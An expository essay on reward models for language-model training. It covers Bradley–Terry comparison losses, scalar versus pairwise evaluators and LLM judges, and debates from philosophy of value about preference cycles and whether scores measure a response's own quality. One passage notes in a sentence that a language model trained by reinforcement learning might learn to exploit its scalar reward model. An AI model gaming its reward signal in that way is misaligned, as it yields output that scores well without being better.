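# Should reward models score each response's own quality, or only compare responses in pairs?

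## How reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model is a learned model that evaluates responses to a prompt. Developers use its output to train a language model or to select among its responses. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that turns people's judgments of text into a training signal. The prompt is whatever the user gives the language model, such as a question, an instruction or the conversation so far, and the response is the text the model returns. An annotator is the person (or, often now, another language model) who judges responses. The usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one the annotator chose.

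In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a typical pair of responses to a prompt asking for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other says the color comes from the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and that choice is all the reward model learns about the pair.

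Reward models learn from human judgments partly because nobody can write down a formula for a good response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats preference data as a stand-in for the objective that developers cannot specify, and adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That supports asking people to judge answers rather than write them, but it doesn't favor comparisons over ratings out of five, which are also judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a more modest case for comparisons in particular, which is that they are simple and map naturally onto probabilistic models of choice. Whether they are also more reliable than ratings is a harder, empirical question.

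Annotators can rate a single response or rank two against each other. For a rating, an annotator sees "Paris is the capital of France, known for the Eiffel Tower" and gives it 4 out of 5. For a ranking, the annotator sees the bare answer "Paris." beside a longer one that mentions the tower, and picks the longer one. Lambert, who gives both examples in *Lecture 8*, reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Annotators often also record how strongly they prefer the winner, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Most developers then discard the strength and keep only which response won.

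The labels are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, in which annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. The annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Because they disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs, a model of their choices has to predict the probability that an annotator will prefer one response to the other.

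### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard choice is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item gets a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Neural networks naturally output numbers that can be negative, so reward modelling writes each strength as the exponential of a score $r$. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$:

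$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the scattering answer has a score of 2 and the "and stuff" answer a score of 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39, $e^1$ is about 2.72, and $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the scattering answer 73% of the time. The log-odds of that preference, $\log(0.73/0.27)$, come to 1, which is the difference between the scores. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the score difference for any pair.

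Training runs the formula backwards, from known choices to unknown scores. Write $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The loss on a pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the scattering answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other one. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, the push vanishes for pairs that the model already gets right with confidence.

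The loss doesn't set a target score for any response. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to recover some of the discarded information about preference strength by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the loss. The margin was larger where annotators had a stronger preference, so the model needed a larger score difference to reach the same loss. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

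Now add 100 to both scores. The scattering answer has 102, its rival has 101, the difference is still 1 and the predicted probability is still 0.73. The loss does not move either. The constant can even be a different one for every prompt: if $h(x)$ is any function of the prompt alone, then

$$\big(r(x,A)+h(x)\big)-\big(r(x,B)+h(x)\big) = r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

and the scores $r(x,y)+h(x)$ fit the data exactly as well as $r(x,y)$ does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states this as a proposition. More data of the same kind does not help, since every comparison is between two responses to one prompt and $h(x)$ cancels every time. So if a model gives 2 to an answer about the sky and 5 to a poem about a goldfish, nothing in the comparisons says that the poem is the better piece of work.

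To set the free constant, the InstructGPT team shifted all the scores before reinforcement learning so that responses written by their annotators averaged zero. The shift is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't change whatever offsets between prompts training happened to produce.

### Three kinds of evaluator

These scores come from a scalar reward model, which takes one prompt and one response and returns one number. To build one, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that maps the model's final internal state to a single number. The loss requires two responses, but the model scores each one separately, and only the loss compares the two scores.

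A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both responses together and returns the probability that the first response is better. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes a pairwise model and a scalar model that were both trained from Llama 3.1 70B. In the comparison below, $r$ is the scalar model's output, and $s$ is the number that the pairwise model computes before the logistic function turns it into a probability.

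| | Scalar reward model | Pairwise preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | prompt and one response | prompt and both responses |
| Output | a score, $r(x,A)$ | a probability, $\sigma(s(x,A,B))$ |
| Probability that A is better | $\sigma(r(x,A)-r(x,B))$ | $\sigma(s(x,A,B))$ |
| Loss if the annotator chose A | $-\log\sigma(r(x,A)-r(x,B))$ | $-\log\sigma(s(x,A,B))$ |
| Loss if the annotator chose B | $-\log\sigma(r(x,B)-r(x,A))$ | $-\log(1-\sigma(s(x,A,B)))$ |

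The losses are almost the same, but in a pairwise model $s(x,A,B)$ does not have to be a difference between two scores. The model can therefore rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible when each response has a single score. For the same reason, swapping the responses is not guaranteed to reverse the result. Nie and colleagues randomly placed the better response first or second during training so that position would carry no information.

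An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates responses by writing text. In a widely used pairwise prompt, the model is told to act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers, explain its reasoning, and finish with a code for "A is better", "B is better" or a tie. In the pointwise form, the model evaluates one response. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes a pointwise judge that must give a whole number from 1 to 10. If three attempts to extract a number fail, the response gets a 5. The benchmark also includes a judge that ranks four responses; the best response then gets 4 points and the worst gets 1.

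*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses "LLM-as-a-Judge" for off-the-shelf models and "generative reward models" for specially trained ones, but both are LLM judges in the sense that matters here. Lambert says that LLM judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks but cost less to set up. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that on some reasoning tasks they typically beat scalar models built on the same base model. These findings can both be true, since a judge that has only been prompted differs from one that has been trained.

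How many responses an evaluator reads at once is a separate choice from the kind of data it learns from. The ordinary scalar model reads one response at a time but learns from comparisons. The judge in *IRPM* (2026) also reads a single response, then writes a critique and a score, but its training rewards it when its scores for chosen responses are higher than its scores for rejected ones. The judge that NVIDIA used for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads two responses together, but gives each its own helpfulness score before ranking them. Some scalar models learn without comparisons, because developers can fit them to ratings or to labels that mark an answer as correct or incorrect.

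### What the verdicts are for

The simplest use of a reward model is to select responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling selects responses the same way, then trains the language model on them.

Reinforcement learning uses the score more directly. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this would drag the model towards whatever odd text happens to score well, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from:

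$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

The free constant doesn't affect best-of-N or this objective. Adding 100 to all N scores leaves the same response on top. For the penalised objective, the ideal language model multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Adding $h(x)$ to the reward multiplies the probability of every response to the prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) proves the equivalent result for a closely related objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the fact that a term that depends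 only on the prompt drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula, which lets developers train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Scores learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't reliably be compared across prompts. Lambert gives a toy example with five prompts and four responses to each, in which a developer keeps the five highest-scoring responses overall. Two of those are for the third prompt and none are for the fifth, because its best response scores only 0.6. Adding 1 to every score for the fifth prompt would put all four of its responses in the top five, even though every comparison between them would come out the same.

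Pairwise evaluators need an extra step before reinforcement learning can use their judgments, because it requires a score for each response and a comparison only judges one response against another. The Nemotron-Cascade 2 team compared every pair of responses to a prompt and aggregated the results. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes that approach and one that needs fewer comparisons, in which every other response is scored relative to a single anchor response. Both approaches run each comparison in both orders to reduce the effect of position. For eight responses, comparing every pair takes 56 evaluations and using an anchor takes 14, while scoring each response alone takes eight. Nie and colleagues used a scalar model's scores to guide reinforcement learning, then judged the result with both the scalar model and a pairwise model, so that a language model that had learned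 to exploit the scalar model would still be checked by the pairwise one.

### One number for one response

The scalar model gives the earlier answer about scattered light a score of 2 when given no other response to compare it with. The score stays the same whatever other responses there are, because the model computes it from only the prompt and the response.

A reward model may give an answer a score of 2, but no annotator gave it that number. Annotators chose between pairs of responses, and as Lambert notes, the chosen response is often just the better of the alternatives shown. Both may be wrong. Training found scores whose differences matched those choices, and adding 100 to every score would match them equally well. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of scores reproduces the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores also depend on which responses were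 compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". That is a fair warning that the scores have no fixed zero point, but it leaves open whether a score measures the response's own quality or summarizes its comparisons with other responses.

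## What can make one response better than another

A scalar reward model scores each response without its rival, but this doesn't settle whether the response has a fixed amount of goodness for the score to measure. Philosophers have argued about a general form of this question since the 1980s, using lives, populations and fireplaces as examples.

The two main positions come from Larry Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* (2014). The Internal Aspects View holds that how good a thing is depends only on its own features. An evaluator can therefore consider each thing by itself, weigh everything that matters to arrive at a degree of goodness, and then compare the results. On the Essentially Comparative View, the alternative helps determine which features matter and how much, so the same thing can have different values when compared with different alternatives.

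A response's own features have to include how well it fits the prompt. "Paris." is a fine response to a question about the capital of France but useless if the prompt asks for a sonnet. Both views can accept this, because the prompt stays the same within a comparison. They disagree only about whether a response's quality can also depend on the response it is compared with.

The dispute matters because of transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B in turn is better than C, A must also be better than C. People rely on it constantly. Temkin describes a buyer with seven cars on a shortlist who test-drives two, drops the worse one, compares the other with a third, and continues until one car is left after six comparisons. Someone could use a pairwise judge to choose the best of seven responses in the same way. But dropping a car for good is safe only if no other car on the list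 is both worse than it and better than the car that beat it.

Temkin thinks "better than" can fail to be transitive. For years he has asked lecture audiences whether they would rather have a certain pain for a while, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. By his estimate, over 95% choose the shorter pain. He also asks whether they would rather have a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month plus two years of torture, or the same life with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Again, over 95% choose the extra bite. But a series of lives could run from the one with torture to the one with the extra bite, with the pain at each step slightly milder and lasting several times longer. Going by the first answer, each life is better than the next. If "better than" is transitive, the life with torture is then better than the life with the extra bite, which almost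 nobody believes.

His explanation is that people multiply intensity by duration when two pains are about equally intense, and stop doing so when one is far worse. So the factors people consider in judging the life with torture depend on which life they compare it with.

Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, thinks the answers show only that human intuitions are inconsistent. He argues that people hold two ordinary principles about pain, neither of them comparative, and that these principles conflict. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, answers that they don't conflict, because one applies only to pains of similar intensity and the other only to pains of very different intensity. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that people hold the principles in this restricted form. The same doubt applies to an annotator whose choices form a cycle, who might be following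 a consistent policy or might just be confused.

### Three principles behind transitivity

Temkin argues that the Internal Aspects View leads to transitivity because, if A's goodness is a higher number than B's, and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. Muñoz points out in *Sources of Transitivity* that this assumes both that values are fixed and that they behave like numbers.

To separate the assumptions, write $V_B(A)$ for the value A has when the alternative is B. Write $\succ$ for "is better than" and $\gg$ for "is a higher value than". Muñoz's principle Scores connects the two, so that being better means having the higher value:

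$$A \succ B \iff V_B(A) \gg V_A(B)$$

Internal Scoring is the requirement that a thing keeps its value whatever the alternative is:

$$V_B(A) = V_C(A)$$

1D Scoring is the requirement that all the values fit on one line. There has to be a function $f$ that assigns a real number to every value, such that

$$v_i \gg v_j \iff f(v_i) > f(v_j)$$

Together, these principles guarantee transitivity. Suppose $A \succ B$ and $B \succ C$. Scores gives $V_B(A) \gg V_A(B)$ and $V_C(B) \gg V_B(C)$. Internal Scoring lets us drop the subscripts, so $V(A) \gg V(B)$ and $V(B) \gg V(C)$. 1D Scoring then gives $f(V(A)) > f(V(B)) > f(V(C))$. "Greater than" is transitive for numbers, so $f(V(A)) > f(V(C))$, and reversing the steps gives $A \succ C$.

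Without Internal Scoring, the proof fails at the point where the subscripts drop out, and a cycle is easy to construct. Suppose A has value 1 beside B and 0 beside C, B has 1 beside C and 0 beside A, and C has 1 beside A and 0 beside B. The higher value wins each comparison, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Muñoz notes that this method is extremely flexible. Giving the winner of each pair a 1 and the loser a 0 reproduces almost any set of verdicts, including transitive ones. This makes the theory hard to refute, but it also means that fitting the verdicts is weak evidence for it.

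1D Scoring only requires the scores to put responses in the right order. The Bradley–Terry model also requires the difference between two scores to determine how often annotators choose the better response. A single score per response can therefore rank responses correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. These preferences are transitive, so scores can rank A, B and C correctly. But under Bradley–Terry, 60% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.41, so A would have to score about 0.81 above C, and annotators would then choose A over C 69% of the time instead of 60%.

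### A cycle in which no value changes

It is less obvious how dropping 1D Scoring could allow a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, if values stay fixed and the higher value always wins.

The earlier question of why the sky is blue might get three responses. Response A is a full page of correct physics, with equations. Response B is a short, very readable explanation that wrongly says the sky reflects the sea. Response C is the single word "Scattering." An evaluator scores each response from 0 to 3 on three criteria.

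| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Adding the marks gives a three-way tie. The evaluator could instead compare the responses criterion by criterion, and prefer either the one with the largest lead on any single criterion or the one that is ahead on most criteria.

| Pair | Who is ahead, and by how much | Winner by largest gap | Winner by majority |
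|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A by 3 on accuracy; B by 2 on clarity and 1 on brevity | A | B |
| B and C | B by 3 on clarity; C by 1 on accuracy and 2 on brevity | B | C |
| C and A | C by 3 on brevity; A by 2 on accuracy and 1 on clarity | C | A |

If the response with the largest lead on any single mark wins, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the response with the higher mark on most of the three wins, the cycle reverses. The evaluator gives each response the same marks in every comparison. Scores and Internal Scoring both hold, as long as a "value" can be a list of three marks and "higher" can mean "higher by the chosen rule". So a preference cycle doesn't show that a response's value depends on which response it is compared with.

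The majority version is Muñoz's main example, adapted from Condorcet's paradox about elections. Three voters can each rank three options consistently while a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Muñoz replaces the voters with criteria.

Comparing totals avoids a cycle even when the totals aren't tied. If accuracy counts double, the totals become 7 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so A beats both B and C, and C beats B. Any method that turns each response's marks into one number and picks the response with the higher number also avoids cycles. The other two methods compare the two lists of marks directly, without producing a number for either response.

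Neither rule is a good way to judge responses, though. Muñoz calls it ridiculous to insist that a thing must be better overall because it is better in two ways, when it is vastly worse in a third. Under the majority rule, B would still beat A if A's accuracy rose from 3 to 3,000. The largest-gap rule depends on the units. If we mark brevity out of 30 instead of 3, B gets 10 and C gets 30, and brevity decides every comparison. C then beats B and B beats A, but there is no longer a cycle.

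A more reasonable rule can also produce a cycle. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield invents the adjective "ertnog". One object is more ertnog than another if it is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and it is heavier. Take three objects that are 11, 12 and 13 inches tall and weigh 5, 4 and 3 pounds. The 11-inch object beats the 12-inch one, and the 12-inch one beats the 13-inch one, because each is heavier than the next. But the 13-inch object beats the 11-inch one because it is two inches taller.

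Annotators could easily produce a cycle of preferences by following instructions that don't obviously lead to one. Suppose they are told to choose the more accurate response, or the clearer one if the two are close on accuracy. Response D scores 1 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, E scores 2 for both, and F scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for clarity. If "close" means a difference of less than 2, D beats E and E beats F on clarity, but F beats D on accuracy.

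Muñoz thinks one of Temkin's examples works like this. Temkin once had a choice between no fireplace, a fairly comfortable one for $800 and a very comfortable one for $1,100. The cheaper fireplace seemed worth $800, and the better one seemed worth the extra $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to pay for any fireplace. Each option's cost and comfort stayed the same across these comparisons. A large difference in cost decided a comparison, but comfort could decide it when the costs were closer.

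### Does the rival choose what counts?

In a debate with Ingmar Persson, Temkin objected to this way of keeping values fixed. Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, argues that a thing's own features can break transitivity without any contribution from the alternative. He starts from the claim that some small physical differences don't affect value. Suppose painful stimulus X is one unit stronger than Y, Y is one unit stronger than Z, and the nervous system only registers differences of at least two units. X feels exactly as bad as Y, and Y feels exactly as bad as Z, yet X feels worse than Z. "Exactly as bad as" would then not be transitive, and Persson thinks the same follows for "better than".

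Temkin (2014) argues in *Reply to Persson* that if Y's value depends only on Y, then Y has one value, which can't equal both X's and Z's when X and Z differ in value. If Y seems to tie with both, either the ties are only near-ties or Y's value has changed between comparisons.

Ties between responses often don't carry over from pair to pair, and annotators' inability to see small differences is usually enough to explain this. Suppose three responses have fixed scores of 1, 1.5 and 2, and an annotator records a tie whenever two scores differ by less than 0.8. The annotator will call the first and second a tie, and the second and third a tie, but will prefer the third to the first. Such ties are therefore much weaker evidence against giving each response a single score than a cycle of clear wins would be.

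Temkin then considers values with several parts, and here his objection threatens the A, B, C example. Suppose a person focuses on one part of Y's value when comparing Y with X, and on another part when comparing Y with Z. Temkin accepts that both parts come from Y's own features, but he classifies the case as Essentially Comparative because the part the person uses depends on whether they are comparing Y with X or Z.

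By that standard the largest-gap rule is comparative, because accuracy decides between A and B while brevity decides between A and C. The instructions about close accuracy are comparative in the same way. Majority rule is not, since each of the three criteria gets one vote in every comparison, yet it still produces a cycle. Temkin complained in his reply that nobody had offered "even the broadest sketch" of how fixed values without single numbers could break transitivity. Majority rule is at least a sketch of how they could, even if it is a poor guide to what is good.

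Muñoz also defends the other rules by distinguishing a change in a thing's value from a change in how much a fixed part of that value counts. He proposes that a theory should have one dimension for each genuine and distinct way a thing can be good. A's accuracy is a good thing about A whether or not it decides the comparison with C. If A's value when compared with C were only its brevity, its accuracy would no longer be good in any respect, which seems wrong.

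Temkin admits that he may be mistaken here. John Broome, another philosopher, holds that two theories of value are equivalent if they always agree about which things are at least as good as which. Still, the difference matters in practice to someone building an evaluator. If the marks are fixed, the evaluator can work them out once per response, store them, and apply the same rule to any new rival. That is a good reason to group the largest-gap rule with majority rule, though Temkin would not.

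Some of the disputed cases involve criteria that don't apply to every option. In Muñoz's example from ethics, one outcome can be good for a person who would never exist in another outcome. The same can happen with responses to a programming question if some lack code, others an explanation and others links to sources.

| Response | Code | Explanation | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | none | 5 |
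| H | 5 | 20 | none |
| K | none | 5 | 20 |

If the evaluator compares only what both responses contain, G beats H on code, H beats K on explanation, and K beats G on sources. We could say that each response keeps its full list of marks and the evaluator skips any mark the other response lacks, or that each response has a different value in each comparison. Muñoz prefers the first description, because H's explanation is still a strength of H when the other response has none.

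### Comparison-dependent value without a cycle

Although fixed values may produce cycles, Handfield argues that values that depend on the comparison can avoid them. Muñoz lists John Cusbert among the other philosophers who doubt that such values conflict with transitivity.

Handfield's argument starts by making the set of available options explicit. Instead of saying that A is better than B, say that A is better than B given the set $q$, and write $A >_q B$. Transitivity then means that for every set $q$,

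$$\text{if } A >_q B \text{ and } B >_q C, \text{ then } A >_q C$$

Suppose an LLM judge prefers A when it compares only A and B, but ranks the responses B, A, C when C is added. Neither ranking contains a cycle, but no fixed score per response can reproduce both, because the order of A and B depends on whether C is present.

This judge violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that adding a third option doesn't change the preference between the first two. Temkin treats IIA and transitivity as principles that support ordinary reasoning and follow from the Internal Aspects View. Handfield's analysis shows that a judge can violate IIA and still have transitive preferences within every set of options.

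Temkin's own cases compare verdicts from different sets of options. A beats B when only those two are available, B beats C when only those two are, and so on. Temkin says people need transitivity across sets too, because they want to carry a conclusion from one decision to the next. Handfield thinks he overrates this benefit. Transitivity within a fixed set guarantees that at least one option is no worse than any other, which is what a person needs in order to choose. Transitivity within a set is enough for best-of-N sampling, where one judge ranks all N responses together, but transitivity across sets is relevant to the car buyer's method, which drops one option at a time after seeing only two.

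Horta asks how anyone could find the best option in the whole series of lives if "better than" isn't transitive, since each life is worse than some other life. Temkin largely agrees that giving up transitivity is no help here, but replies that philosophers are after the truth, which may be inconvenient. That is a fair reply about the nature of value, but it is less help to a developer, who still has to return one response to a user.

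A comparison can also stay transitive because it leaves some pairs unranked. Handfield defines another adjective, "fleepish", so that one object is more fleepish than another only if it is at least two inches taller. Objects closer in height are unranked. Objects have no degrees of fleepishness, because unranked objects would then have equal degrees and compare the same way with everything else. An 11-inch object and a 12-inch one are unranked, but a 13-inch object is more fleepish than the first and not the second. There are still no cycles, because if A is at least two inches taller than B, and B is at least two inches taller than C, then A is at least two inches taller than C.

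Handfield notes that when every pair has a ranking and the order is transitive, one can always assign numbers that reproduce the order. With four responses, the worst gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on. These numbers can serve as fixed values even if the evaluator ranked the responses by comparing them. He calls this highly suggestive but perhaps not decisive. His caution seems right, because the numbers may no longer reproduce the ranking once the set of options changes.

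A ranking can be transitive even when each item's score depends on what else is being ranked, as in a sports league. If teams are ranked by wins, the ranking is transitive because each team has one number, which stays the same whichever two teams are compared. But a team's wins depend on who else is in the league. Suppose A beats B but loses to C and D, while B beats both C and D. B finishes above A, with two wins to one, although A won their match. If C and D were not in the league, A would finish above B. Muñoz, who uses this example, credits Michael Huemer with the point that transitivity requires values to stay constant across comparisons but does not require them to come from a thing's intrinsic properties.

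Developers do something similar when they turn pairwise wins into scores for reinforcement learning. The scores never form a cycle, even if the comparisons behind them did. But each score depends on which other responses were in the group, so sampling a different group could reverse the order of two responses even though neither has changed.

### Three readings of a reward model

The philosophers were arguing about what makes outcomes good and did not propose applying their distinctions to reward models. Doing so gives three ways to understand what an evaluator's verdicts depend on. In the table, $x$ is the prompt.

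| Reading | What a response has | How it wins | Can the verdicts cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per response | a score, $r(x,A)$ | by having the higher score | No |
| Several numbers and a fixed rule | a list of scores that stays the same against every rival | by the rule, applied to both lists | Depends on the rule |
| Comparison-dependent value | a value that can change with the rival, $V_B(x,A)$ | by having the higher value in that comparison | Yes, but they need not |

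A response's value is intrinsic if the prompt and the response determine everything it brings to a comparison, whether that value is one number or several. If annotators systematically preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, one number per response could not explain their choices exactly. Several numbers per response still could, as could a value that depends on the other response in the comparison.

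An ordinary scalar reward model necessarily follows the one-number reading. A pairwise preference model reads both responses at once, so it could follow any of the three, and we can't tell which from that fact alone. It might score each response separately and subtract, or it might apply something like the rule about close accuracy. Developers have also built models that explicitly keep several numbers per response.

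It can be harder to tell whether an LLM judge scores each response's own quality or compares responses. The Nemotron-Cascade 2 judge gives each response a separate helpfulness score, but the same response might get a 4 beside a weak rival and a 3 beside a strong one. RMGAP's ranking judge gives the best of four responses 4 points however bad it is, so those points depend on the other three responses. The ranking itself might not depend on comparison, since a judge that gave each response a fixed, unreported score could produce the same order.

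Handfield distinguishes two claims, and the distinction is especially useful for pairwise models. The weaker claim is that items have no degree of goodness of their own. The stronger claim is that the features of A and B together don't settle which is better, so the answer depends on some further fact, such as the presence of C. A pairwise model that sees only the prompt, A and B can be comparative only in the weaker sense. Even if every response's apparent value changed with its rival, Handfield would not count the model as comparative in the stronger sense, because the two responses together still determine the verdict. The stronger claim can be true only of an evaluator that sees at least three responses or some other outside information.

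A judge that prefers whichever response comes first is wrong on all of the readings. Temkin and Horta agree that "better than" is asymmetric, meaning that if A is better than B in a given context, then B is not better than A in that context. Swapping the order of two responses doesn't change which responses are being compared, so a verdict that changes with the order is an error, not evidence that value is comparative.

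Unless the rule is limited, there is no clear line between giving each response several numbers that a fixed rule compares and letting a response's value depend on what it is compared with. With enough numbers, the list could identify the response, and the rule could be a table of which response beats which. That would fit any set of verdicts, just as giving 1 to each winner and 0 to each loser does. Muñoz excludes such tricks in philosophy by requiring every dimension to be a real way of being good. For a trained model, the distinction has to rest on something observable, such as whether a few numbers stored for each response predict the model's verdicts on pairs it hasn't yet judged.

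### A fixed score need not measure quality

The word "intrinsic" makes it easy to confuse the claim that a score depends only on the prompt and the response with the claim that it measures how good the response is. In a passage from his 2012 book that Muñoz quotes, Temkin describes an outcome's fixed value as its real or true value. That is natural when the subject is goodness itself, but a trained network's score may not measure how good a response is, even if it depends only on the prompt and the response.

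A reward model that counts words would give the page of physics a high score, the story about the sea a lower one, and "Scattering." a score of 1. A response's score wouldn't depend on the response it is compared with, all the scores would fit on one scale, and the rankings would be transitive. Muñoz's three principles hold if "better" means "longer". They also hold if the score is the negative of the word count, which makes "Scattering." the best response. The principles give no reason to prefer either scoring rule, and neither rule measures whether the physics is right.

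Stable scores, or verdicts that never form a cycle, don't show that a model ranks better responses higher. A model that had learned to reward length would pass those tests more easily than a careful judge who weighed accuracy against clarity and sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Annotators who only compare responses in pairs may still be judging a quality that each response has by itself. Temkin observes that the car buyer will often be much more confident about which of two cars is better than about exactly how good either one is. Similarly, an annotator might miss an error when reading a mathematical proof alone, then notice it at once beside a proof that handles the same step correctly. The comparison helped the annotator find the error, but the error was already in the proof.

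## What a score fitted to comparisons measures

A scalar reward model scores each response alone, so its scores have the form of ratings of each response's own quality. Their meaning is less clear, because the model was trained to match a particular set of comparisons.

### Winners, losers and the log ratio

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the comparisons instead of assuming that true scores exist. Imagine sorting the responses to one prompt into a pile of winners and a pile of losers. Write $p_+(y\mid x)$ for response $y$'s share of the winners and $p_-(y\mid x)$ for its share of the losers. Now suppose the piles are independent, so that knowing which response won a comparison is no help in guessing which one lost. The odds that A beats B are then

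$$\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = \frac{p_+(A\mid x)\;p_-(B\mid x)}{p_+(B\mid x)\;p_-(A\mid x)}$$

Taking the logarithm leaves a term about A minus a term about B, which is what the Bradley–Terry model requires. The score is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

If A makes up 40% of the winners and 10% of the losers, its score is log 4, or about 1.39. If B makes up 20% of the winners and 20% of the losers, its score is 0. The model predicts that A beats B 80% of the time. Counting directly gives the same answer, since A beats B in 8% of all comparisons (0.4 × 0.2) and loses to B in 2% (0.2 × 0.1).

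In this case, the score measures how much more typical a response is of winners than of losers. Developers can make the winners and losers independent by having a good model write every "chosen" response and a bad model write every "rejected" one. But then nobody has judged any pair, and the score only measures how much more likely the good model was than the bad model to write that response. An excellent answer in a style the good model never uses could score badly.

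Independence often fails. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of data in which someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. Bradley–Terry scores might still fit such data, but they aren't guaranteed to.

To see what training does when no scores fit, suppose annotators choose A over B with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$. The average loss on that pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) \;=\; H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

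The first term, $H(p)$, depends only on how much annotators disagree, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real preference and the predicted one. Training minimizes the average of this divergence over the dataset, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. If some set of scores matches every preference, the weights make no difference. Otherwise the model has to be wrong about some pairs, and errors on rarely compared pairs add less to the average.

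Pukdee and colleagues tested this on two synthetic sets of preferences with the same best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. Those scores fit the first set exactly but not the second. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores learned from the second set fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But the predicted probabilities for that set were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, against 2.8 points for the first set, because even the best-fitting scores could not reproduce its preferences.

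### How the majority's favorite can score lower

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. A beats both of the others and B beats C, so there is no cycle, and anyone reading the results would rank the responses A, B, C.

But no Bradley–Terry scores fit all three win rates. The log-odds are 0.20 for A over B and 2.94 for B over C, so A should score 3.15 above C and beat it 96% of the time. It beats C only 60% of the time. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives C a score of 0, A 1.06 and B 1.43.

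| Pair | Annotators' preference | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 41% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 95% | 81% |

B gets the highest score although most annotators prefer A to B. A developer using best-of-N sampling with these scores would return B.

Removing C from the data leaves only the comparison of A against B, so A now scores 0.20 above B, even though neither the responses nor anyone's opinion of them has changed. The order also flips if C stays but annotators compare A with B more than 3.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. At exactly 3.5 times, A and B tie.

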